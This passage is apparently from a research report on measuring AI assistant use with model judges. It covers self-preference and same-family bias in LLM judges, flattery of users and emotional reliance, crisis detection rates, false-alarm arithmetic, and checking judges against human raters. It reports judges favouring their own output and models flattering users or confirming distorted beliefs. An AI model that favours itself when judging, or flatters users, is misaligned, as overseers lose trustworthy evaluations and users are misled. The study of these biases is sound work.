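The size of the error depends on how many silent users were satisfied. Suppose that out of 1,000 users, 300 approve of the work, 150 complain and 550 leave silently. A judge that treats silence as success reports a success rate of 85%. The true rate is 74% if 80% of the silent users got what they wanted, but 52% if only 40% did, and the judge reports 85% in both cases. The measured rate would also rise if users opened new chats instead of complaining about bad answers.

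Missing later exchanges may also explain part of the gap in success rates between Anthropic's products. Claude counted 67% of chats as successful but only 49% of API records. Appel and colleagues suggest that chat users get better results because they can clarify and correct as they go. However, an API record holds a single exchange, so a step in a longer job may look unfinished even though the job later succeeded. Anthropic could test this by cutting a sample of chats down to single exchanges and having Claude score them again. If their success rate fell toward 49%, the record format would explain much of the gap.

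A company could learn about silent users directly by asking a random sample of them a one-click question the next day, once they have had time to use the result. It could also check how many users make nearly the same request in a new chat within an hour, which usually means the first answer wasn't good enough.

### Success by schooling and task length

Harder tasks have lower measured success rates, though the differences are often small. Claude estimates how many years of schooling a person needs to understand each prompt. In chats, the success rate is 70% for tasks that require less than a high school education and 66% for tasks that require a college degree. The rate is 61% for software development and 78% for managing personal life.

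Success also falls as tasks get longer. In API traffic, the rate drops from about 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more. A straight line through the data crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. Success declines more gradually in chats, where Appel and colleagues had to extend the line to about 19 hours before it reached 50%. On METR's benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell to 50% at two hours.

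These figures are hard to compare because METR assigns the tasks, while Claude's users choose their own. People tend to bring Claude work they expect it to handle, which raises the success rate. They can also divide a long job into steps and correct mistakes along the way. Appel and colleagues point out that a better model might not raise the measured rate, because people may give it harder work. The rate could therefore stay flat for two years even if models improved rapidly.

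Claude also estimated the task lengths, and its estimates span a narrower range than the actual lengths, so the figures of 3.5 and 19 hours may not match real hours.

### Do experienced users succeed more often?

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that experienced users have more successful conversations. It split a sample of Claude.ai conversations from February by whether the user had signed up at least six months earlier, then compared the groups using Claude's judgments of whether each conversation succeeded.

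| Comparison | Experienced users' lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All conversations | About 5 |
| Within the same O*NET task and narrow group of requests | About 3 |
| Also adjusting for model, type of use and country | About 4 |

Anthropic suggests that people may learn to use Claude better with practice. It also acknowledges that early adopters may be more technical, and that people who got poor results may have quit before the sample began. All three explanations depend on Claude judging success as accurately for experienced users as for newer ones. It may not, because experienced users could produce transcripts that merely look more successful.

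Experienced users, whose prompts took more schooling to understand, may, for instance, make more precise requests. A judge can easily confirm that a reply contains "ten multiple-choice questions with an answer key", but it is much harder to confirm that the answer key is correct. Experienced users may also have learned that arguing with a bad answer wastes time, and so abandon the chat and start again. A judge that treats silence as approval would count the abandoned chat as a success.

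Some differences could work the other way. Experienced users go back and forth with Claude more and are less likely to hand over a whole task at once. That gives them more chances to say that a draft works, but also to complain.

It would not take much of a difference to produce the whole gap. Suppose both groups truly succeed 60% of the time, and the judge recognizes 90% of the successes. If it also passes 30% of new users' failures and 40% of experienced users' failures, the measured rates are

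0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66% for new users, and

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70% for experienced users.

The four-point lead in this example comes entirely from the judge's error. Anthropic's controls for task, model and country wouldn't remove it, because the error depends on how people write and react while doing the same task.

Anthropic could test this by showing the judge only the original request and the final result, without the user's comments. If the gap shrank, the comments would explain part of it. Anthropic could also check whether experienced users' code passes automated tests more often. Following the same people for a year would help separate learning from differences between early and late adopters, but it wouldn't solve the problem with the judge, because how people write prompts also changes with practice. Experienced users may well get better results, but a lead of three to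 five points is too small to establish that without knowing the judge's error rates for each group.

### Earned and unearned preference

Self-preference is harder to measure than it sounds. A strong model that votes for its own answers most of the time may be right to do so. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate votes that a judge's answers earned from votes they didn't. In their setup, the judge chooses between its own answer and another model's, and an independent standard, such as an answer key, determines which is really better. They define bias as how often the judge votes for itself minus how often it deserves to win:

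bias = (1 − A) × U − A × (1 − E)

A is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better. E, the earned preference, is the rate at which the judge votes for itself in those cases. U, the unearned preference, is the rate at which it votes for itself when its answer is worse.

For example, suppose a judge has the better answer in 60 of 100 comparisons. It votes for itself in 54 of those 60 and in 16 of the other 40, so E = 0.9 and U = 0.4. It votes for itself 70 times in total, 10 more than it should, and the formula gives a bias of 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10. A second judge also casts 16 unearned votes for itself but votes against 16 of its own better answers. Its bias is zero, although it makes 32 mistakes and the first judge makes 22. Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on U.

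Even a high U doesn't prove favoritism. A model that got a question wrong may also be unable to recognize the right answer when judging, so it might pick a wrong answer regardless of its source.

Roytburg and colleagues test for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model. The judge compares it with the same better answer as before. Self-preference is whatever remains after subtracting one voting rate from the other:

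self-preference = rate of votes for its own worse answer − rate of votes for another model's worse answer

They reproduced the experiments of four earlier studies, with 37,448 pairs of answers in all. On average, evaluator uncertainty, meaning the judge's general difficulty in telling which answer is better, accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant effect. Results varied a lot between judges:

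| Judge and test | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over votes for another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple-choice knowledge | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, multiple-choice knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, general instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

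Some judges clearly favored their own answers, and larger models tended to do so more. The samples for the larger models are small, though, because those models got few questions wrong. The results on multiple-choice knowledge are based on 50 questions for Qwen and 58 for Llama 3.3. For open-ended tasks such as summaries, other AI models decided which answer was better, so the standard is less certain. Most of the judges are also older than the models that companies use now. Having judges reason step by step before voting didn't reliably reduce their favoritism and seemed to increase it in Qwen models.

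### Why uncertainty still matters

The 89.6% figure eases the concern about favoritism, but it doesn't show that the success rates are accurate. If Claude fails to notice a wrong date in the teacher's quiz, the published rate is too high whether Claude favored itself or didn't know the date. In the table above, Llama 3.3 chose the worse answer about 42% of the time even when another model had written it.

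Self-measurement makes this problem worse because the judge shares blind spots with the model it is judging. A judge from another model family might catch some of the resulting errors, even if it is no more accurate overall.

A judge's errors can also hide how much harder long or complex tasks are. Suppose the true success rate is 70% for short tasks and 40% for long ones, and the judge recognizes every success. If it also passes 20% of the failures on short tasks, where mistakes are easy to spot, and 60% of the failures on long ones, it will report a 76% success rate for both.

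| Tasks | True success rate | Failures counted as successes | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 70% | 20% of 30% = 6% | 76% |
| Long | 40% | 60% of 60% = 36% | 76% |

The 30-point decline disappears. A milder version of this could help explain why Anthropic found a difference of only four points between tasks that require little schooling and those that require a college degree. If repeating the measurement with a stronger judge lowered the success rate mostly for the harder tasks, the original judge was probably missing failures there.

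### Some judges are harsher on themselves

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favor their own answers over others of roughly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the judges, first scored the answers to 100 questions. Yang and colleagues then paired answers whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each of twenty models chose between its own answer and the one paired with it, seeing the pair in both orders. A choice counted only if the model picked the same answer both times.

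Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed almost no preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which judged the conversations in Anthropic's January 2026 report, favored its own answers least. It chose its own answer in 19% of pairs, compared with 42% for a given answer when both were by other models.

This makes it less likely that favoritism inflated the January success rates, but doesn't rule it out. Sonnet 4.5 may have judged its own answers more harshly because of something about their style. Yang and colleagues subtract the 42% baseline to remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, but the baseline comes from other models' answers, so it can't correct for whatever is unusual about the judge's own. A judge that favors long answers and writes short ones would seem biased against itself even if it never recognized its own writing.

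Yang and colleagues had models with strong preferences choose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced the models' bias by an average of 31.5%. Anthropic found that a simple success question worked better than a detailed one. The two findings are compatible because a detailed question can reduce favoritism in comparisons and still be a worse way to decide whether a conversation succeeded.

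### What a label does

A judge might recognize its own work by its style, or it might be told who wrote it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of being told the author by using material with no writing style to recognize. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences, 30 times over. The models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, such as originality and coherence.

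The first experiment hid the source of each selection from the judges. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores, and Opus 4.7 rated its own about half a point higher. But some models' selections received high scores from nearly every judge, and some judges gave high scores to everything. After adjusting for both and leaving out two judges that barely varied their scores, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points, effectively zero. Including those two judges raised the average to 0.18 points, but that effect was no longer statistically significant when the calculation allowed self-preference to differ between judges.

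The second experiment added a label saying that the selection was either the judge's own or from another language model. Half of the labels were false. Selections labeled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher than those labeled as another model's, and it made no significant difference who had really made them. All ten judges gave higher scores under the self-label, though not in the same way:

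| Judge | Change from blind score when labeled as its own | Change when labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labeled as its own and left the rest almost unchanged. GPT-5.5 instead lowered its scores for work labeled as another model's. In a follow-up with research proposals, labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its scores for novelty, excitement and overall quality but lowered its score for feasibility. Because the label's effect varies by question, it has to be measured separately for each one.

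It is often obvious which AI wrote a transcript. The assistant may give its name, the user may address it as Claude, or the judge may be asked whether Claude completed the task. Any of these could act like a self-label. Chae and colleagues tested only explicit labels and say the effect of subtler cues, such as style, is still unknown.

A difference of 0.28 points on a seven-point scale also doesn't translate directly into a change in the success rate. A label can change a yes-or-no verdict only in close cases. If 15% of conversations were close and a self-label changed a third of those verdicts from failure to success, the rate would rise by five percentage points.

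This kind of error would mostly cancel out when Anthropic compares teachers with programmers, because all the conversations carry the same label. It wouldn't cancel out if Anthropic used Claude to compare Claude with a competitor's product. Many of the judges lowered their scores for work labeled as another model's, so the competitor could lose points even if Claude gained none.

### Preference for the same family

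Blinding hides a model's name but not its writing style, and models from the same developer may write alike. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges prefer answers from other models in their own family. The study used larger and smaller models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) and collected 9,312 judgments. No judge assessed its own answers.

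The obvious approach is to check whether a Qwen judge supports Qwen answers more than it supports other answers. This confuses favoritism with quality, because Qwen had the strongest answers and every judge tended to support them. By that measure, Qwen judges look heavily biased and Yi judges look almost neutral. Awuni and colleagues instead compare how much support different judges give to the same family's answers:

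| Family of the answers | Support from judges in the same family | Average support from other judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

The Qwen and Yi judges favored their own model families equally. Gemma favored its own family by 8.4 points and Llama by 3.4, and the average across the four judges was 6.7. This preference didn't shrink when Awuni and colleagues adjusted for answer length or for human reviewers' blind verdicts.

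One likely reason is familiarity. Language models assign a probability to each successive piece of text, and text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it as text from other families. Adjusting for predictability reduced the measured family effect by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because something else could make the same text both more predictable and more appealing.

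Family preference could affect Anthropic's figures because one Claude model judges the work of several Claude models. Awuni and colleagues studied older open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the effect in current Claude models could be much larger or smaller.

### Position, length and better human work

Judges that compare two answers are also sensitive to order. In the same study, swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% of pairs for Gemma judges. Random variation alone can't explain rates that high. If a judge picks a given answer with probability p regardless of order, the winner changes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. The Gemma judges must often have chosen by position, and the judges generally favored the answer shown first.

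This problem arises only when a judge compares two answers. Length can affect both comparisons and scores given to one transcript at a time. Yang and colleagues note that earlier research found judges giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra text added nothing. If a new model writes longer replies than the old one, its measured success rate could rise for that reason alone.

The research group Epoch AI tests models on work that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch holds the models to the same standards as human employees. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met those standards on any task. On research tasks, the models also preferred their own output to better human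 work.

That finding shows that the older models in many academic studies aren't the only ones that judge their own work poorly. Their poor judgment could reflect self-preference, but the newer models may also have been unable to see why the human work was better, since they also struggled to pick out the key findings. The control used by Roytburg and colleagues would help distinguish these explanations. If the models also preferred another model's inferior research to the better human work, self-preference would be an unlikely explanation.

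### From comparing answers to scoring conversations

Roytburg, Yang and Awuni and their colleagues all had judges choose between two answers. A judge of transcripts instead reads one conversation, often with many turns, and decides whether the work succeeded. It can't compare the work with a better answer to see what is missing, but it does see the user's reactions. A seven-point bias in comparisons therefore can't simply be subtracted from a 67% success rate.

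Chae and colleagues come closer because their judges scored one item at a time, but those items were lists of story ingredients and research proposals. Awuni and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges favored models from their own family when scoring single answers. None of these experiments directly tests absolute scoring of whole conversations, so a company that publishes success rates needs to test its own judge on the kind of transcript it scores.

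### How to test a judge of transcripts

The test needs conversations whose outcomes are already known. Coding tasks with automated tests and mathematics problems with answer keys are good sources. A researcher can also create failures, for example by changing three dates in a correct quiz. For other kinds of work, human reviewers can judge the outcomes. The collection should include work by models from at least two companies, with plenty of failures from each, because a judge that passes everything will look accurate on a set of mostly successes.

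1. Blind the author. Replace model and product names with a neutral term such as "the assistant", both in the transcript and in the question to the judge.
2. Add labels to some copies. Present the same transcript once without a label, once as the judge's own work and once as another model's. Any change in the verdict comes from the label, so this step works even when the true outcome is unknown.
3. Swap judges across families. Have a judge from each company score all the transcripts.
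4. Compare the verdicts with the known outcomes, separately for successes and failures.

Suppose the blinded test gives these results for failed conversations:

| Judge | Failed Claude conversations counted as successes | Failed GPT conversations counted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 40% | 30% |
| GPT | 34% | 32% |

The Claude judge passes Claude's failures ten percentage points more often than GPT's. But the GPT judge also passes Claude's failures two points more often, which suggests that they are slightly harder to spot. The remaining eight points are the sum of the two judges' leniency toward their own families. If the two are equally lenient, each accounts for four points. Checking this requires a third judge from an unrelated family.

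Since the transcripts are blinded, labels can't explain those eight points, but each judge may be missing errors that it would have made itself. To separate this from favoritism, the researcher can look only at tasks that both models failed, where each judge is probably as uncertain about the other model's work as about its own. If the difference disappears, it came mostly from missed errors.

If labels change the verdicts, the company should remove them before scoring. If a judge misses its own family's errors, a judge from another family should catch more of them. But in this example, both judges pass about a third of all failures, whichever model produced them. Swapping one for the other would leave most of the scoring errors in place, so the company would need a more capable judge, or one that can run the code and look up the dates.

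The researcher can use the same collection to test how the judge scores conversations when the user doesn't reply to the assistant's last message. The researcher makes three copies of each failed conversation, ending one with the user's thanks, one with a complaint, and one right after the assistant's last message. The assistant's work is identical in all three, so any difference in the success rate comes from the ending.

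## Measuring behavior and effects on users

A conversation can succeed at its task and still be bad for the user. Suppose the history teacher describes an argument with her head of department. Claude assures her that he is a bully and writes a furious email, and she thanks it. A judge would probably count that as a success, and the teacher might give it a thumbs-up. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, values or actions. Measures of success and satisfaction can miss this kind of harm, so companies have built separate measures for it.

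### What a transcript can show

These measures mostly cover flattery of the user (often called sycophancy), emotional reliance on the model, loss of the user's own judgment, and signs of a crisis such as suicidal thoughts. In each case, a judge can see what people and models write but not what happens afterwards.

| Measure | Visible in the transcript | Outside the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | The model confirms a doubtful belief | Whether the user believes it and acts on it |
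| Emotional reliance | The user writes that nobody else understands her | Whether she sees her friends less |
| Loss of judgment | The user asks for the exact words of a breakup message | Whether she sends it, and whether it expresses what she wanted |
| Crisis | The user mentions suicide | How much danger she is in, and whether she gets help |

Sharma and colleagues handle this gap by measuring what they call disempowerment potential. They compare it to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls the patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about the illness, but this does harm only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers their best interests. An AI judge can detect that a user has Claude write all her messages to her partner, but it usually lacks information about her values, so it can't determine whether the messages fit them.

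The researchers also looked for actual harm, using signs such as regret or actions based on false beliefs. Some users returned to say they had sent a message Claude drafted and that "it wasn't me". This method finds only people who return to the same conversation. It works especially badly for false beliefs, because someone who still believes a conspiracy theory has no reason to express regret.

### Three company studies

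Besides Anthropic's study, two from OpenAI measure behavior and effects on users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) worked with the MIT Media Lab to look for emotional cues in conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of a mental health emergency.

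| Study | Sample | Judge | Human check | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 for screening, Claude Opus 4.5 for ratings | One person rated 50 conversations | Severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations |
| Phang and colleagues | Over 3 million ChatGPT conversations, starting in late 2024 | 25 classifiers run by a language model | A small set of internal examples | Emotional cues rare for most users, but present in over half of conversations for a few |
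| OpenAI | Recent ChatGPT traffic, sample size not given | Automated detection based on written definitions | Clinicians reviewed the approach and rated the model's replies | Possible psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users |

In Anthropic's study, Haiku first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, which left about 110,000. Opus then rated these from "none" to "severe" on seven scales. Three covered risks to the user's beliefs, value judgments and actions. The other four covered conditions that might increase those risks, such as treating Claude as an authority. The risk to beliefs could be rated severe if Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability in the user. Moderate or severe risks appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those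 about software.

For the human check, one person rated each of the 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% is weaker evidence than it seems, because a judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". It also counts confusing "moderate" with "severe" as agreement, although the headline rate depends on that distinction. With only one human rater, the check can't measure how often two people would have agreed.

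Phang and colleagues gave no accuracy figures for their main classifiers, which flagged cues such as loneliness, requests for support and the model's use of pet names. But they could check the classifiers indirectly against a survey that about 400 of the users they studied had also answered. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to trigger the classifiers more often, so the classifiers seem to detect something real, but this doesn't show how many individual labels are right.

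OpenAI's figures come with more expert involvement, but most of it went into judging the model's replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies in serious mental health situations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If half the replies were undesirable, chance agreement would be 50% and Cohen's kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. These agreement rates don't measure how accurately OpenAI detects users in crisis, which the 0.07% depends on.

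Sharma and colleagues cite 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, of whom 0.07% is about 560,000 people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. It warned that these estimates could change significantly as its methods improve.

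### Labels that exaggerate problems

According to Anthropic's guidance for outside researchers, Claude tends to overstate problems in its own behavior, though a company's own model might be expected to understate them. When someone asks about harm, Claude tends to name even minor problems, and cluster names can magnify them. The instructions for naming clusters slightly favor names that clearly describe harmful behavior, and a name tends to reflect the most worrying conversations in its group. Anthropic's examples include ordinary legal guidance that becomes "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats that becomes "overconfidence".

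Suppose Claude agrees with the user in 200 conversations. In 190 of them the user is right, and in the other ten Claude is flattering someone who is wrong. If the tool groups all 200 under "uncritical sycophancy", it will report twenty times as much flattery as there was. This bias is useful for enforcement staff, who would rather check some harmless conversations than miss a dangerous one, but it is a serious fault when measuring how common a behavior is. Anthropic's published accuracy figures don't cover judgments of behavior or emotion, so they don't show whether the tool avoids this error.

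A classifier can also flag the reverse of the behavior it was meant to detect. Sharma and colleagues were looking for users who treated Claude as a master, but their classifier also flagged users who made Claude call *them* "Master".

The wording of a category can make ordinary behavior sound like a problem, even when Claude follows instructions correctly. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study of 249,834 Claude.ai conversations, found "friction" in 49.7% of them. The definition included misunderstandings, unmet expectations and rounds of clarification, so the teacher's request for an easier third week would probably count. The researchers recognized that friction can be useful and had Claude judge separately whether it led to progress. The study also labeled 81.5% of conversations "blunt", a category that covers any request without softening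 language, such as "ten questions on steam engines".

Other wording can make results look too reassuring. Shao and colleagues report that people led the work in 72% of conversations, but this doesn't show that most users keep their own judgment. The definition Claude received for this category was that the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task", which is true of most chats, including ones in which the user accepts everything Claude suggests. The study's measure of what users did with the output is more informative. They appeared to use it unchanged in 21% of conversations about the least consequential tasks and 13% of those about high-stakes tasks, though some may have edited it later.

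The choice of denominator also affects the result. Shao and colleagues found that 56% of conversations with a task they could assess involved consequential or high-stakes work. About a third of conversations had no such task, so the share of all conversations was about 37%. Anthropic's summary described the result as over half of Claude conversations, without mentioning that the figure covered only those with an assessable task.

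The Stanford team checked its questions on WildChat by comparing Claude Haiku 4.5's answers with the team's own on ten conversations per question. The answers matched 56% of the time at first, and the team revised the questions until all the answers matched. Because it revised and tested the questions on the same conversations, this perfect agreement is weak evidence of how accurate Haiku would be on new ones. Even ten correct answers out of ten on new conversations would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 74%.

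### When most alarms are false

The most serious problems are also the rarest, and a judge can be right about nearly every conversation while most of its alarms are wrong. Suppose 0.1% of conversations involve a real crisis. The judge has a sensitivity of 90%, so it catches nine out of ten of these, and a specificity of 99%, so it correctly leaves alone 99 out of 100 of the others. In a million conversations:

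- 1,000 involve a crisis, and the judge flags 900 of them.
- 999,000 do not, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of these, or 9,990.
- The judge flags 10,890 conversations in total, or about 1.1%. Only 900 of the flags, about 8%, are right.

A company that published the share of flagged conversations would report a rate eleven times too high. Improving the sensitivity would hardly help, because catching every crisis would add only 100 correct flags. Specificity matters far more:

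| Specificity | Conversations flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.09% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 0.19% | 47% |
| 99.99% | 0.10% | 90% |

OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote to its estimates, comparing them to tests for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Its announcement doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity of its detection, so readers can't tell which row of a table like this applies.

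Anthropic's rate of 0.076% limits how common false alarms could be, since a process with 99% specificity would have flagged about 1% of conversations. But most of the flags could still be errors. The rate corresponds to about 1,140 flagged conversations out of the 110,000 that passed the screening. If Opus wrongly rated seven in every thousand of those 110,000 as severe, it would produce about 770 false flags, or two-thirds of the total. A check on 50 conversations is far too small to detect an error rate that low.

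Missed cases lower the estimate. When Sharma and colleagues tested the screening step on conversations that users had rated, it removed 12% of those the full classifiers labeled moderate or severe. That test used Claude's own ratings as the standard, so it couldn't detect cases that both steps missed. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can also be easy to miss because they are subtle or spread across many messages.

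The two kinds of error are especially hard to weigh for harm that has already happened. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. They consider this a likely lower bound, since many people never report what happened next. That is reasonable if nearly all the flagged conversations are real cases, but the researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples to test the classifiers on. The confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for classification errors.

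Measured rates also depend on whether a company counts messages, conversations or users. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages but 0.07% of weekly users. One person with a real problem probably sends many worrying messages, while false alarms may be scattered across different people. Suppose everyone sends 50 messages a week, the classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000, and one flag is enough to count a user. Only a tenth of the flagged messages would be false alarms, but they would add about 0.05% of all users to the count, which is most of the 0.07%. OpenAI doesn't explain how it gets from messages to users, so this example only illustrates how much the method could matter.

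Long conversations create a similar problem. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of messages and one flag marks the whole conversation, it will mark about 5% of harmless ten-message chats and 39% of harmless hundred-message chats. Heavy users would then seem more emotional partly because they write more. Phang and colleagues acknowledged this bias and ran an analysis to adjust for it. For the live ChatGPT data, they had the model assess whole conversations instead of individual messages.

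### Why transcripts can't establish causes

Even perfectly labeled transcripts would not establish whether the AI affected the user. The Oxford study of users' feelings covered about 250,000 Claude conversations. In early results summarized by Anthropic, users were more positive when Claude was warm, pushed back when it refused or disagreed, and became more intellectually engaged when it was eccentric. The patterns among states such as absorption, frustration and enjoyment closely resembled those in a separate study of everyday web browsing.

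Claude's warmth may improve people's moods, but cheerful people may draw warmer replies. The judge also reads both sides at once, so Claude's friendly tone may influence its rating of the user. Researchers could test this by running the judge once on only the user's messages and once on only Claude's. If the link between Claude's warmth and users' moods disappeared, it probably came from the judge.

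Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe risks rose, most sharply around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have behaved differently, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

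Better models could raise the measured rate of risky conversations by making fewer mistakes. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 500 complaints about basic errors and 50 risky conversations. If a better model reduces the complaints to 200 and nothing else changes, the risky share rises from 5% to about 7%. A shift toward personal topics can't explain the whole observed increase, because rates also rose within the topics with the highest risk. The researchers did not attribute the trend to any single cause.

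Comparing people who choose voice with people who choose text can give a misleading picture of how voice affects users. In an analysis of nearly 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, Phang and colleagues found that most of their classifiers for emotional cues triggered three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when they randomly assigned people to voice or text in an experiment, they found no clear evidence that voice users had more emotional conversations, and the classifiers for the model's own messages triggered more often in text. They concluded that people looking for emotional engagement tend to choose voice.

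### Designs that can measure effects

Surveys can cover what happens after a conversation. Anthropic acknowledged that its transcript tool showed only what happened within conversations, and built Anthropic Interviewer, in which Claude interviews people about topics such as how they use its output. Surveys can also measure regret directly, which appears in a transcript only if the user returns to express it. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots, asked participants after five days whether they regretted sharing information about themselves.

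Linking answers to usage data, as Phang and colleagues did, lets researchers compare what people report with how they behave. However, people choose whether to reply. Phang and colleagues received 4,076 responses through a pop-up on ChatGPT's website, although the voice feature they were studying was at first available only on phones.

Following the same people over time avoids mistaking a change in who uses the product for a change in individual users. Phang and colleagues tracked about 6,000 heavy voice users for up to three months. For those with at least 14 days of use, they calculated whether the daily share of conversations with each emotional cue was rising or falling. Most users' shares stayed flat or fell, while a small group's rose. The data can't show whether ChatGPT caused those increases or something else did, such as a breakup or bereavement.

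Random assignment deals with that problem, because life events should be about equally common in every group. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment with voice and text in full. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics, which made nine groups. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the study.

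The clearest result is that the engaging voice increased daily use of the chatbot by about 42% compared with text. People averaged 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 4.35 with text.

Results on well-being are harder to interpret because they adjust for time spent with the chatbot, which weakens the benefit of random assignment. Among people who spent the same amount of time, those using the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower than text users on a five-point scale of emotional dependence and were slightly less lonely. But six minutes a day is average for the engaging voice and unusually long for text, so text users who chat that long are keener than the voice users they are compared with. If keen users are more likely to become dependent, the adjustment makes text look worse than it is.

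Fang and colleagues also found that people who used the chatbot more ended the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less social. They describe this as an impact of daily use, but they didn't randomly assign how long people used the chatbot, and lonely people may have chosen to use it more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better or worse than not using one. Loneliness fell slightly overall, which could reflect the season or the holidays.

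A researcher can test flattery more directly by randomly assigning people to a flattering or non-flattering model and measuring what they do next. Sharma and colleagues cite 2025 research by Cheng and colleagues on real conflicts between people, in which participants who interacted with a flattering model became less willing to repair the relationship. The teacher's transcript would never show that kind of effect, since she might just stop speaking to her head of department.

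Experiments of this size can measure common effects but are too small to measure rare emergencies. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.07%, a study of 981 people would include, on average, fewer than one person with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Finding 100 such people in a week would take about 143,000 participants. Researchers also can't ethically deliberately expose people to serious harm, and Phang and colleagues argue that users should give informed consent to any experiment on their emotional well-being. Companies will have to rely largely on transcripts to study rare emergencies, so they need clinicians to check both the flagged cases and the model's replies.

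## Validating against human raters and correcting the totals

A company can publish an accurate total even if its judge makes mistakes, as long as it knows how often the judge errs in each direction. It can then correct the overall share of successes or crises without correcting individual labels. To find those error rates, people have to label some of the same transcripts independently. Many studies do little of this. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 medical studies that used model judges. In 13 of them, no human expert helped to check the judge, and in another 21, only one to four did.

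### Designing the check

Suppose Anthropic wanted to check how well Claude recognizes coursework, one of the three purposes it assigns to conversations. A sound check would have six steps:

1. Define the quantity. The company decides what counts as coursework, and whether it wants a share of messages, conversations or users. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, advise economists to ask how they would label each text if time and money were no constraint. That procedure, usually careful reading by an expert, becomes the standard for the judge.
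2. Draw a random sample from the real traffic. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) criticizes the common practice of checking a judge on whatever examples are convenient, without justifying how many. The company can oversample rare cases if it records each conversation's chance of selection.
3. Have several people rate the sample blind. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), a study of AI systems that refine scientific hypotheses, raters worked from the exact prompt that the judge received. They saw neither each other's labels nor the judge's.
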